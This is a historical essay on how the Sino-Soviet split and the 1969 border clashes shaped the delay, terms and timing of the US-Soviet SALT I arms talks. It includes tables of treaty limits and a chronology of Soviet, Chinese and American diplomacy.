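# The Sino-Soviet Split, Triangular Diplomacy and the Timing of SALT I

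## The Sino-Soviet split and the arms talks: background

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over long-range nuclear weapons. They opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and ended in Moscow on 26 May 1972, when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements known together as SALT I. The ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years.

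China took no part in the talks. Over the same three years, though, Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their common border, and the United States and China, which had no diplomatic relations, arranged for Nixon to visit Beijing. He went in February 1972, three months before he visited Moscow. How much credit China deserves for the arms agreements depends on which part of their history one is trying to explain.

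### How the Soviet Union and China fell out

The Soviet Union and China signed a treaty of alliance on 14 February 1950, a few months after Mao Zedong founded the People's Republic. The alliance was uneasy from the start. Stalin told Mao at their first meeting that he did not want one, then changed his mind, according to the Wilson Center's *The Sino-Soviet Alliance, 70 Years Later* (2020), a guide to documents from both countries' archives. The two governments still worked together closely for most of the 1950s. They coordinated their part in the Korean War, Moscow sent aid and engineers, and Soviet specialists helped with China's nuclear programme.

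The split has no single start date, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Sino-Soviet Ties* dates the decline in relations from 1956, when Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin and Mao took this as a blow to the unity of the Communist bloc. In 1958 a Soviet proposal for a joint submarine flotilla led Mao to tell the Soviet ambassador that Moscow had never trusted the Chinese. In 1959 Khrushchev withdrew an offer to give China a sample atomic bomb. In 1960 he stopped all aid, called home more than 1,000 technicians and ended more than 200 industrial projects. In 1962 Moscow supplied jets to India while India was fighting China. The quarrel was also doctrinal. The Marxists Internet Archive's *Sino-Soviet Split* records that the Soviets called the Chinese "splittists" and the Chinese called the Soviets "revisionists".

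Soviet relations with the United States froze in 1965, even though Moscow was already at odds with Beijing. Brezhnev and the other leaders who had removed Khrushchev the year before took a harder line over the American bombing of North Vietnam. US analysts at the time blamed the rivalry with China, according to a summary of the Johnson years by the Office of the Historian, the State Department office that publishes the official record of US foreign policy. They thought Moscow was competing with Beijing for the loyalty of militant Communist parties and would sacrifice better relations with Washington to win it. The analysts inferred this without evidence from Soviet files. If they were right, the split could push the superpowers apart as well as together.

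By 1969 the dispute had led to fighting, first on the Ussuri River and later on the Xinjiang border. That August *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, warned that Moscow would be willing to use nuclear weapons if war broke out, as the historian Lewis Siegelbaum notes in *Border Clashes with the Chinese*.

### Why Washington did not talk to Beijing

After Mao's victory in 1949, the United States continued to recognise the defeated Nationalists, who had moved to Taiwan, as the government of China. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950, and Chinese aid to North Vietnam angered Washington again in the 1960s, as *United States announces that it will recognize communist China* (2009) recounts. Full diplomatic relations began only on 1 January 1979.

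Before 1971, the only formal contact between the United States and China was through their ambassadors, who had met sporadically for fifteen years, later in Warsaw. The Office of the Historian calls these meetings fruitless. More sensitive messages had to go through third countries. In ChinaFile's *The First American Official to Visit China since 1949*, a participant in the exchanges recalls that Pakistan's ambassador would bring handwritten Chinese messages to the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and collect handwritten replies.

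According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), the split led the United States to rethink the benefits of better relations with China at a time when the Soviet Union was the greater threat. Nixon was already looking for an opening to China when he took office in January 1969, and within weeks he ordered a review of China policy.

### The weapons

SALT dealt with two kinds of offensive missile. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are based on land, usually in underground silos, and can reach the other superpower's territory. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are hard to destroy in a surprise attack because an enemy has trouble finding the submarines that carry them. From the late 1960s, engineers could also fit one missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. These multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) mattered for arms control because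 a country could multiply its warheads without adding missiles.

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars to track incoming missiles and launches interceptor missiles to try to destroy them. Each superpower deterred the other by keeping enough missiles to strike back after being attacked. If one side could shoot down most of the other's surviving missiles, the other would want more missiles to get through. Limits on defences could therefore remove a motive for building more offensive missiles, which was the reason for bargaining over both together.

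The two arsenals were asymmetrical, which made them hard to compare. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, the Soviet Union was adding ICBMs fast when the talks began, including very heavy ones that might threaten American silos, and had a small ABM system around Moscow. The United States had stopped adding missiles but was preparing to put MIRVs on those it had. Its planned ABM system, Safeguard, was to have up to twelve sites. Moscow wanted to limit only ABMs and continue its missile programme. Nixon and Kissinger wanted limits on both, and they counted on using Safeguard as a bargaining chip.

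### What SALT I limited

The final bargain gave each government part of what it wanted. The limits on each side were as follows.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, frozen | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on SLBM launchers, reachable only by retiring older launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
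| ABM sites | 2 | 2 |
| ABM launchers, and interceptors at launch sites | 200 of each | 200 of each |

The Interim Agreement sets no number for ICBMs. It only bars both countries from starting new fixed launchers after 1 July 1972, and the Soviet figure is an estimate that includes silos still under construction, according to the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* with commentary (2021). The United States could reach its submarine ceiling by giving up 54 older ICBMs, which would keep its total at 1,710 launchers, compared with a Soviet starting total of about 2,358.

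The agreement was a better bargain for Washington than it looks because of what it left out. It did not cover bombers or the number of warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, so both countries could go on fitting MIRVs to the missiles they were allowed to keep. It did not cover mobile land-based missiles either, after the Americans failed to get a ban. The agreement forbade converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the delegations could not agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile. The freeze was meant to hold for five years while the two governments negotiated something better.

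The ABM Treaty was much stricter, and it had no expiry date. Each country could defend its capital and one field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each site. Each site had to fit within a radius of 150 kilometres, and the centres of a country's two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart to prevent it from joining them into a wider defence. The treaty banned nationwide defences and any sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based ABM system. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's text of the treaty (1972) includes a protocol of July 1974 that cut the allowance to one site each. Either party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The United States withdrew in June 2002.

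Neither agreement mentions China. The ABM Treaty did forbid the two parties to transfer ABM systems to other countries, and the Soviet delegation stated that it would claim the right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more of theirs. The chief US negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected that claim twice. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), in the Federation of American Scientists' text, defined an ICBM by the shortest distance between the continental United States and the continental Soviet Union, so it did not count land-based Soviet missiles with a shorter range, which might well have been able to reach China.

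### How Nixon and Kissinger negotiated

In the diplomacy behind the agreements, linkage meant making progress on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. Nixon tied improvements in relations with Moscow to Vietnam, the Middle East, arms control and trade. Soviet leaders had used the same practice in 1967, when they held off Johnson's proposals for arms talks by insisting on settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East first.

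Triangular diplomacy meant improving relations with both Communist powers so that each feared being left out. Nixon often called it "the game", according to the Office of the Historian, but he denied to Soviet officials that he was pursuing this strategy.

The back channel was the private line between Kissinger and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. From January 1971 it ran alongside the official arms talks, which alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. Smith's delegation to those talks did not know that the two men were negotiating on the same subject. On 9 January Kissinger offered Dobrynin an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union also agreed not to start building new ICBM launchers. Dobrynin reported agreement in principle in February. The Soviet leadership then turned to its party congress and did not accept the outline until late April. On 20 May the two governments announced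 that they would work out an ABM agreement together with certain limits on offensive weapons. Nixon and Kissinger meanwhile prepared a cover story for the Secretary of State, William Rogers, whom they had not told about the negotiations.

Nixon began taping his conversations on 16 February 1971, and Garrity and Mahan count about 100 substantive discussions of SALT on the tapes by the end of May. These discussions are excellent evidence of how Nixon and Kissinger hoped China would affect Soviet policy, but much weaker evidence of why the Soviet leaders acted as they did, because the two men were mostly guessing at Soviet motives from what Dobrynin chose to tell them.

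### The order of events

Many of the dates in the American-Chinese column below come from a chronology that Kissinger's aide Peter Rodman compiled in *Who Invited Whom?* (1971). Most of the others come from the State Department's summary of *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Vol. XVII, China, 1969-1972*. Zhou Enlai was China's premier and Yahya Khan was Pakistan's president.

| Date | Soviet Union and China | United States and China | United States and Soviet Union |
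|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1968 | | | Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, announce that they will hold arms talks |
| 20 August 1968 | | | Kosygin proposes opening the talks on 30 September; Warsaw Pact forces invade Czechoslovakia, and Washington postpones |
| December 1968 | | | Johnson's White House gives up on a last summit, to which Nixon had objected |
| February 1969 | | Nixon orders a review of China policy; Beijing cancels a Warsaw meeting | |
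| March 1969 | Troops fight on the Ussuri River | | |
| June–September 1969 | Clashes on the Xinjiang border; *Pravda* issues its nuclear warning | Nixon eases trade controls, tells Pakistan and Romania of his interest in China, and ends the naval patrol of the Taiwan Strait | |
| October 1969 | Both governments agree to reopen border talks | | |
| 17 November 1969 | | | SALT opens in Helsinki |
| January–February 1970 | | Ambassadors meet twice in Warsaw; China offers to receive a US envoy | |
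| Spring 1970 | | China cancels further Warsaw meetings after the US invasion of Cambodia | |
| October–December 1970 | | Nixon offers an envoy through Yahya Khan; Zhou Enlai accepts | Moscow formally proposes an agreement on ABMs alone |
| January–February 1971 | | A message through Romania says that Nixon himself would be welcome | Kissinger and Dobrynin agree in principle to couple ABM limits with a missile freeze |
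| April 1971 | | China invites a US table tennis team; Zhou renews the invitation to Nixon or an envoy | Moscow accepts the outline of the SALT bargain |
| 10 May 1971 | | Nixon secretly accepts | |
| 20 May 1971 | | Washington tells Beijing of the SALT announcement and promises no agreement directed against China | Joint announcement on SALT |
| 9–15 July 1971 | | Kissinger visits Beijing in secret; both governments then announce Nixon's visit | |
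| 30 September 1971 | | | The two governments sign an agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war |
| October 1971 | | Kissinger returns to Beijing | Announcement of a Moscow summit for May 1972 |
| 21–28 February 1972 | | Nixon visits China | |
| 8 May 1972 | | Nixon writes to Zhou to explain the mining of North Vietnam's harbours | Nixon goes ahead with the mining, two weeks before the summit |
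| 22–30 May 1972 | | | Moscow summit; Nixon and Brezhnev sign SALT I on 26 May |

The dates alone rule out the simplest version of the claim. Johnson and Kosygin had agreed to hold talks eight months before the fighting on the Ussuri, so the fighting cannot have started the superpowers' interest in them. Likewise, Moscow accepted the outline of the bargain in April 1971, nearly three months before anyone outside a small circle knew that Kissinger was going to Beijing. However, Soviet leaders could read about the American table tennis team's visit to China, and they may have guessed at more.

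### Four questions instead of one

Whether China brought about SALT I is too broad a question to answer well, because it combines four things that China might have affected separately, and even in opposite directions. For example, the border war could have delayed the talks, while the opening to Beijing could have sped up the summit.

1. When did the talks start? The Soviet government had proposed 30 September 1968, and the delegations met on 17 November 1969. Any effect of the border fighting has to fit inside that gap of nearly fourteen months. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had already upset the first date, and a change of president in Washington fell within the gap.

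2. What terms did the negotiators discuss? The silence of the two agreements on China does not settle this, because a delegation can press a proposal for months and then drop it. The evidence lies in the records of the talks.

3. When did the two governments fix the summit? In January 1971 Kissinger was hoping for a signing in Moscow that autumn. The meeting took place the following May. What needs explaining is therefore a matter of months, and of why the Soviet leaders committed themselves when they did.

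4. Why did the summit survive? In 1965 American bombing of North Vietnam had been enough to freeze relations with Moscow. In May 1972 Nixon mined the harbours of the same Soviet ally, and Brezhnev received him two weeks later. By then Nixon had already been to Beijing, but he and Brezhnev also had an arms agreement almost ready to sign, and either fact might account for the difference.

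## How the 1969 border fighting delayed the start of talks

SALT opened in Helsinki 413 days after the date Kosygin had first proposed. Soviet and Chinese troops fought during the later part of this delay, but the fighting cannot explain all of that part, because the Soviet government was waiting for the Americans until June 1969.

### From the Ussuri to Xinjiang

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River with no military value, which the Russians call Damansky. A treaty of 1860 had made the river the boundary, and Moscow held that the line ran along the Chinese bank, which would make every island Soviet. Beijing regarded the treaty as one of several that Russia had forced on a weak China. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001), a collection of declassified American documents, puts the Soviet dead at about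 50. The two armies fought on the island again on 15 March, with much larger forces. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), a study for a US defence agency, Gerson thinks the Soviets probably started the second battle in retaliation, though CIA analysts at the time blamed the Chinese for both.

According to Gerson, Mao wanted a small Chinese attack to deter a large Soviet one. The Soviet Union had been building up its forces near the border, and after invading Czechoslovakia it had announced the Brezhnev Doctrine, which treated a threat to Communist rule in one socialist state as a threat to all of them. Mao concluded that China had to show it would fight. So the invasion that led Johnson to postpone the arms talks also helped cause the border fighting. The Soviet leaders took the ambush as evidence that China was becoming more aggressive, rather than as a defensive act.

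Moscow responded by offering border negotiations while also making threats. Beijing would not negotiate unless the Soviets first acknowledged that the old treaties were "unequal", and in May it agreed only to low-level talks about river navigation. More fighting followed, including an especially bloody clash on 13 August on the Xinjiang border, thousands of kilometres west of the Ussuri. According to Cohen's *Soviet Thinking About the Danger of a Sino-US Rapprochement*, a top-secret CIA study of February 1971, the Soviets aimed there to return "ten blows for one" and wipe out the Chinese unit.

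### The threats against China's nuclear sites

China had been a nuclear power for only five years, and its arsenal was rudimentary. Beijing dismissed the hints about using nuclear weapons that Moscow began making in March, but they became harder to dismiss in August. That month Boris Davydov, a KGB officer under diplomatic cover, asked William Stearman of the State Department how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear weapons facilities. On 27 August, CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments similar questions. In early September, the Soviet military attaché in Tehran told an American that his country "would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons" if the Chinese attacked with major forces.

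American officials disagreed about how seriously to take this. Allen Whiting, a China scholar who had seen the intelligence on Soviet deployments, warned Kissinger in mid-August that an early Soviet offensive was likely and might include strikes on the nuclear sites. The intelligence agencies were less alarmed. In their joint estimate, they saw "at least some chance" that Moscow was preparing to act, but judged that neither government wanted a full-scale war. On 10 September Secretary of State Rogers wrote to Nixon that his department put the odds of a strike at less than fifty-fifty and considered Davydov's question a "curiosity". Kissinger wrote in the margin of another memorandum: "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly."

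Later writers have not settled what the Soviet leaders intended. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was trying to frighten the Chinese, testing American reactions to a real plan, or both, and thinks only Soviet archives or former officials' memories could decide it. Cohen was more confident, writing that Moscow "threatened -- but only threatened" in order to stop Chinese patrols from entering territory the Soviets claimed and to get negotiations started.

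Gerson calls the episode a rare case of successful nuclear compellence, the use of nuclear threats to make another state do something, in this case negotiate. This claim does not depend on whether Moscow meant the threats. On this account, Helms's briefing was the turning point. Beijing probably reasoned that the danger must be real if the Americans took the Soviet soundings seriously enough to publicise them.

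The general claim is plausible, but Chinese leaders seem to have feared a Soviet attack before the supposed turning point. Zhou Enlai spoke of a Soviet "preemptive attack" to a Pakistani air marshal, Nur Khan, who told Kissinger by early August, three weeks before Helms spoke and before the Chinese defeat in Xinjiang. As early as June, State Department analysts had detected a "genuine fear" of attack behind China's war propaganda. Helms may have made an existing fear worse. It is also hard to separate the effect of the nuclear threats from that of the Xinjiang defeat two weeks earlier.

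On 11 September Kosygin met Zhou at Beijing airport, and the two premiers agreed to ease tension on the border and hold talks. On 7 October Beijing announced that the talks would take place. But China's leaders remained afraid, and began to suspect that Moscow would use the negotiations as cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By the middle of the month Mao and the other central leaders had left the capital. On 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has ever done so, according to Gerson. The border talks opened in Beijing two days later. On 25 October Moscow announced that SALT would begin on 17 November.

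### How much of the delay was Soviet

Those last two dates make the border fighting look like the cause of the delay. Dividing the 413 days according to what was holding up the talks helps to test whether it was.

| Period | Days | What was holding up the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1968 to 20 January 1969 | 112 | The US postponement after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, then the change of president |
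| 20 January to 11 June 1969 | 142 | Nixon's review of US strategy |
| 11 June to 25 October 1969 | 136 | Moscow's failure to answer a US offer of a date |
| 25 October to 17 November 1969 | 23 | Notice before the opening |

On the day Nixon took office, the Soviet Foreign Ministry said it was willing to discuss limits on strategic arms, as Russian Life (2007) recounts. Nixon wanted to review US strategy first, and the review lasted through the spring. On 5 May Dobrynin dined with Llewellyn Thompson, a former US ambassador to Moscow, and told him that the delay had left the Soviet side with "great suspicion and distrust" of American purposes. *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel*, a collection of State Department documents, includes Thompson's record of the evening. Three days later Rogers could still say only "early summer". Dobrynin replied that fixing an opening date was more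 important than the place. On 27 May Kosygin wrote to Nixon that, on the timing of the talks, "we await your views".

This exchange took place two months after the battles on Zhenbao. The Soviet leaders kept asking for a date for arms talks. If the border war had by itself put them off, they could easily have dropped the matter, since the Americans were not pressing them. Asking arguably committed them to nothing while Washington was plainly not ready to answer, but nothing in the spring record suggests that Moscow was using the American review to conceal its own reluctance.

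The Soviet delay began on 11 June, when Rogers told Dobrynin that the United States could start talks on 30 or 31 July and suggested Vienna or Helsinki as the site. Dobrynin was about to leave for Moscow and promised to report the offer as soon as he arrived, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The Soviets had still not answered by the end of September. Gerard Smith opened the talks in Helsinki in November, although he had ranked it last of the possible sites and thought it unfit for winter negotiation.

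If Moscow had accepted the first date offered, the delegations would have met 110 days earlier than they did. The border crisis therefore delayed the talks by at most 110 days, about a quarter of the whole gap, and probably by less, because the Americans were not fully ready either. On 12 July, less than three weeks before the proposed opening, Kissinger told Dobrynin that he hoped soon to review and approve the US delegation's instructions. That same month the White House was only just setting up the Verification Panel, a committee to study whether the United States could monitor Soviet compliance with an agreement. The State Department's *Focus of Research and Principles of Selection for Foreign Relations* describes nine months of American preparation before SALT, which would run up to the autumn.

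### The CIA's explanation

Cohen treats the SALT delay as part of a larger subject, growing Soviet anxiety about a deal between Washington and Beijing. In the 1950s Moscow had welcomed contacts between the two governments because they made a war over Taiwan less likely. The worry began in 1966 and early 1967, when American officials started making friendly gestures to Beijing just as armed incidents broke out on the Soviet border. By 1969 Soviet officials saw almost any American remark about China as an attempt to exploit the fighting. When Senator Edward Kennedy proposed better relations with Beijing on 21 March, a senior *Pravda* commentator complained that he had done so while Soviet soldiers were dying on the border.

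Cohen argues that Soviet leaders delayed SALT because they believed Washington expected a Soviet Union fighting a border war to bargain from political weakness. They therefore preferred not to start talks while more clashes were likely. They also feared that if the clashes grew into a big war, the United States would go beyond small gestures and side with China in earnest. So they dealt with China first, using a campaign of threats to make the Chinese stop patrolling and start negotiating. Until the campaign worked, they shelved SALT, talks about the status of Berlin, and an agreement with West Germany to renounce the use of force. Moscow named a date for SALT five days after the border talks opened.

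Besides the sequence of events, Cohen relies on what Soviet officials and journalists told foreigners that autumn:

- In early September a Soviet newsman in Washington hinted that the reply on SALT would have to wait while Moscow tried to clarify the American attitude towards Beijing.
- On 8 September a Soviet representative at the United Nations connected the hesitation with the political constraint Moscow would face if it had to take punitive military action against China.
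- In early October a Soviet speaker, unnamed in the released text, was asked what the Kosygin–Zhou meeting meant for relations with the United States, and for SALT in particular. The answer was that "we may now have greater freedom".
- On 13 October the second secretary of the Soviet embassy in London, a KGB officer, called on American diplomats there and said that one word explained the missing reply: "China".
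- On 3 November, after the announcement, the acting editor of the Soviet magazine *New Times* told an American diplomat in Moscow that preoccupation with China had caused the delay "in part".

Cohen also noticed a change in what Soviet leaders said in public. In 1968 Gromyko, the foreign minister, had devoted half of his annual United Nations speech to disarmament. On 19 September 1969 he left the subject to the end and did not mention SALT, although Nixon had complained there the day before about the lack of a Soviet reply. Gromyko emphasized Soviet strength and the destructive power of Soviet nuclear weapons. Cohen took this as a sign that the leadership was sensitive to any suggestion that China had weakened it.

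Cohen calls China "one important element in the mixture of reasons" for the delay and says there were undoubtedly others, without naming them. Cohen also qualifies most statements about Soviet motives with "apparently" or "probably".

### Testing the explanation

Probably none of the people Cohen quotes was in the room when the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed SALT. They were also talking to Americans, and they had a reason to blame China. Moscow wanted Washington to stop courting Beijing, and claiming that the courtship was delaying arms control served that purpose. The newsman came close to saying so in his September hint.

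On the other hand, the Soviet leaders were eager that autumn to deny that China was giving them trouble. In mid-October President Podgorny told the US ambassador in Helsinki that the border was an "easy problem" they would settle quickly. A KGB officer who blamed China for the missing reply was therefore admitting what his government was trying to hide. The explanation also turned up in Washington, New York, London and Moscow over two months, and the last version came after the delay was over, when there was less to gain from it. The statements are decent evidence that China had something to do with the delay.

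These accounts are much weaker evidence for Cohen's particular reason, fear of bargaining from weakness. The diplomat at the United Nations was talking about freedom of action, since a government about to bomb its neighbour does not want to be in the middle of disarmament talks. The newsman described a government waiting to find out whose side the Americans were on. The London officer did not explain how the fighting delayed the talks. Cohen treats these as support for one account, but they have different implications. For example, if Moscow was delaying talks to keep open the option of a strike, then the threats of August were more than a bluff, contrary to what Cohen believed.

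Some independent evidence supports the idea that Soviet leaders hated to look needy. Dobrynin told Thompson in May that Moscow had instructed him more than a month earlier not to raise the arms talks himself. The leadership was annoyed by American press stories that economic pressure was making it eager to negotiate. Leaders that sensitive about seeming economically weak would probably have been even more sensitive about seeming weakened by a war.

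The best Soviet document for checking the theory is *Memorandum of conversation of the Ambassador of the USSR A.F. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1969), a report on the meeting with Kissinger of 12 July that went to the members of the Politburo. It dates from the second month of the Soviet silence. Dobrynin discusses China at length but never advises holding back on SALT, because of China or for any other reason. He mentions arms control only in passing, in a list of subjects that Nixon wanted to discuss and in the remark about unfinished American instructions.

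The report does mention China in discussing a different nuclear agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Nixon had proposed that the two governments ratify together. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had the impression that Nixon attributed Soviet reluctance to the quarrel with China and a Communist Party meeting, which made it a bad time to be seen acting together with an American president. Beijing was accusing the Soviets of colluding with Washington, and a joint ceremony would have seemed to prove it. Starting SALT could have caused the same embarrassment. But this is only Dobrynin's guess about how Nixon explained Soviet motives, and Dobrynin himself advised against dragging out the ratification.

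Another passage comes closer to Cohen's view. Kissinger had hinted at "other alternatives" if North Vietnam kept obstructing the peace talks in Paris. Dobrynin warned the Politburo to be ready for American military action in Vietnam, especially if China's "provocative course" against the Soviet Union gathered strength. So at least one senior Soviet official thought that trouble with China might embolden the Americans.

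In the same conversation Kissinger assured Dobrynin that Nixon would avoid giving Moscow reason to think the United States supported China's anti-Soviet course. He said the Soviet Union would remain the main rival of the United States throughout Nixon's presidency, because China could not threaten the United States for years to come. If the Soviet leaders believed this, they had less reason to fear negotiating during the border crisis. Cohen reports that Soviet officials nearly always doubted such assurances or completely disbelieved them. Within days of Kissinger's assurance, Washington relaxed its restrictions on travelling to China and buying Chinese goods.

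Other Soviet behaviour that summer is harder to reconcile with the theory. On 15 June, four days after Rogers offered a date, Gromyko sent a telegram to every Soviet embassy. He warned that the idea of pressing the Soviet Union "from two flanks", NATO and China, was gaining ground in Washington, and told diplomats to show restraint and flexibility and avoid complications with the United States. Agreeing to arms talks would have been the easiest way to keep the Americans friendly. Moscow was also willing to bargain with Washington about the Middle East. On 17 June it delivered a counterproposal for an Arab-Israeli settlement and asked to move those talks to Moscow. Perhaps SALT was different because it dealt directly with military strength. The theory depends on that argument, but Cohen does not make it.

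The shelving of the Berlin issue is also weaker evidence than Cohen suggests. West Germany was about to hold an election, and in May Kissinger had advised Nixon to wait for the new government in Bonn before starting full talks about the city. The Soviet leaders also had domestic business, as they were drawing up a five-year plan and their generals were arguing for new weapons. But they probably did not need the time to work out a negotiating position. Dobrynin told Thompson that the position prepared for the 1968 talks contained only general principles, and that the Politburo would settle the details once the talks had begun.

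The timing in October fits the theory fairly well, except that Moscow did not wait for the border talks to start, let alone for the border to become calm, before approaching Nixon about SALT. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger on 17 October to ask for a meeting with Nixon so that he could deliver a message from the Soviet leadership about SALT and relations in general. China had publicly agreed to negotiate ten days earlier, but the border talks were still three days away, and China went on nuclear alert the day after the call. The Soviets seem to have needed a Chinese commitment to talk, which would let them negotiate with the Americans without an open-ended war with China. Cohen adds that once both sets of talks were under way, Moscow was anxious to keep the Chinese at the table, partly because a breakdown would weaken its position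 in SALT. Brezhnev even called Zhou "comrade" in a speech on 27 October, a courtesy that Soviet leaders had apparently not shown him in public since 1966.

The border crisis probably delayed SALT by some weeks, and by three and a half months at most. It is a reasonable guess that Moscow delayed because it feared bargaining from weakness, and Soviet records of the Politburo's discussions of Rogers's offer could confirm this.

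### Why Beijing turned to Washington

The Soviet threats and the border fighting also made better relations with the United States more urgent for China, which was already interested in talks. In November 1968, three months before the first battle, China sounded out the incoming Nixon administration about Taiwan, but it then cancelled the meeting planned for February. China faced one hostile superpower on its northern border and another, allied with Taiwan, off its coast, and it could not prepare for war with both.

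The change was visible by late summer. Burr includes a State Department cable of 25 August about Chinese "feelers" for improved relations. Officials in Washington were struck by how often these came with "new and more urgent expressions of concern" that the Soviets were about to attack. A week earlier, Whiting had told Kissinger that China now needed the United States to balance the Soviet Union and that this gave Nixon an opportunity. He also urged steps to assure the Chinese that Washington was not colluding with Moscow. According to Burr, Whiting's briefing significantly influenced Kissinger's thinking about China.

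The Soviet threats, however, first led China to negotiate with Moscow. When asked on 25 September about reopening the ambassadors' talks in Warsaw, Zhou said only that the situation was "complicated". Some listeners thought that the Chinese leaders were divided. Cohen's simpler explanation was that Zhou had just promised Kosygin to hold border talks and wanted to start those first. Mao also would not give way on Taiwan out of fear of the Soviets. In late August, when Beijing was deeply worried about an air strike, the chief editor of China's news agency in Hong Kong dismissed Washington's new trade and travel rules as "chickenfeed" and demanded the removal of all American troops from the island.

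The border talks gave China little relief. The Soviets refused to pull back from disputed territory or withdraw the forces they had massed nearby, and a Chinese deputy foreign minister complained angrily that threats had forced his country to the table. In early December, after SALT had opened, Chinese Foreign Ministry officials described Soviet participation in SALT as a message to Beijing that Moscow had no worries in the west and could turn its full military attention to China. SALT, which the border crisis had delayed, thus gave Beijing another reason to approach the Americans.

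Within two weeks of the start of the Sino-Soviet border talks, a Chinese diplomat in Prague indicated that his government was ready to resume the Warsaw meetings with the United States. On 3 December Chinese diplomats responded well to an American approach at a fashion show in Warsaw. On 7 December Beijing announced the release of two American yachtsmen it had held for a long time, and on 11 December the US ambassador to Poland, Walter Stoessel, paid an unprecedented visit to the Chinese embassy. Three days later Moscow called its chief negotiator, Vasily Kuznetsov, home from Beijing, probably to press the Chinese for concessions. Chinese radio reported his departure together with Stoessel's visit to show the Soviets that China could turn to the United States instead.

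Kuznetsov returned on 2 January 1970 and asked to resume the talks at once. The Chinese kept him waiting for two days while they went ahead with plans to meet the Americans, and on 9 January they announced that the meeting would take place on the 20th. An official of the Chinese news agency said privately that his government had timed the announcement to have a "discomfiting effect" on the Russians.

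Cohen thought this was mostly a manoeuvre, and that China meant to show just enough flexibility to alarm Moscow without conceding anything important to Washington. Brezhnev leaned towards the same view. He told the party's Central Committee in December that the Chinese were probably using the Warsaw contacts to put pressure on the Soviet Union, although he also considered the possibility of a real "change in line". Both men underestimated what was happening. By the time Cohen finished the study, Zhou had already accepted a US envoy in the secret messages passed through Pakistan.

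## China as a subject in the negotiations

The second round of SALT opened in Vienna on 16 April 1970. Eight days later China put its first satellite into orbit, which meant that it would probably have long-range missiles within a few years. By the end of the month the Soviet delegation was asking the Americans what the two governments should do about a nuclear attack by "a third party", without naming a country.

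### The proposal on provocative attack

Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation, first raised the idea as the last of three related items. Gerard Smith summarised them in a telegram of 30 April, quoted in the editors' notes to his *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970). Semenov wanted measures to guard against accidental and unauthorised launches, an understanding of what to do if one happened, and ways to reduce the risk of war "through provocative attack by a third party". His only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol. Such a limit had obvious military appeal for Moscow, since it could have kept American submarines farther from Soviet targets, but it had little to do with China, which had no nuclear missiles at sea.

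The danger Semenov described was real, because a government that sees a missile on its radar has only minutes to work out who fired it. A third country could therefore start a war between the superpowers by mistake or on purpose. The risk is greatest if one of them plans to launch on warning, firing its own missiles before the incoming ones land. Semenov had hinted at such a policy on 27 April, when he said that ICBM silos might already be empty by the time an enemy struck them. According to *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* (Lambert, 1973), a history written inside the US arms control agency, Smith asked him on 12 May whether he meant that a government should act on a "possibly fallible reading of signals". Semenov replied that his remark had nothing to do with accidental or provocative launches. On 19 May Smith told him that the Nixon administration had not considered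 launch on warning and invited a similar Soviet statement. Semenov thanked him for clarifying the American position.

Officials in Washington were already wary of joint action. Lambert records that before Smith spoke on 12 May, they had him revise his draft to avoid any suggestion that the two countries might set up joint systems for dealing with accidental or unauthorised launches. Their caution concerned the superpowers' own weapons, and no one had yet made a written proposal about third countries.

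Dobrynin went further on 10 June, during an evening with Kissinger on the presidential yacht. When Kissinger asked what Moscow meant by a limited agreement, Dobrynin answered that it would probably prefer a limit on ABMs together with "some general agreement about protection against provocative attacks". He explained that he meant attacks by third countries. Kissinger told him this was almost certainly unacceptable and that a package with ceilings on all strategic forces would be more useful.

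In early July, Semenov handed Smith a written version of the proposal at a concert in Vienna. By the usual account, the two governments would have acted together to prevent a provocative attack if they learned of one in advance, and retaliated together if they were too late to stop it.

### What the two powers would have had to do

Suppose a single Chinese missile had hit a Soviet city. Under a simple notification agreement, Moscow would have asked Washington whether the missile was American. Washington would have denied it and might have passed on what its radars had detected. The Soviet Union could then have dealt with China as it chose, and the United States would have had no further obligation.

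Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would also have had to agree that China was guilty and then help punish it. The duty to prevent an attack was even more troublesome, because the two governments would have had to share intelligence about China's preparations and decide together when one was threatening enough to stop, perhaps by force. A year earlier, Boris Davydov had asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The agreement would have let Moscow present such an attack as a joint responsibility.

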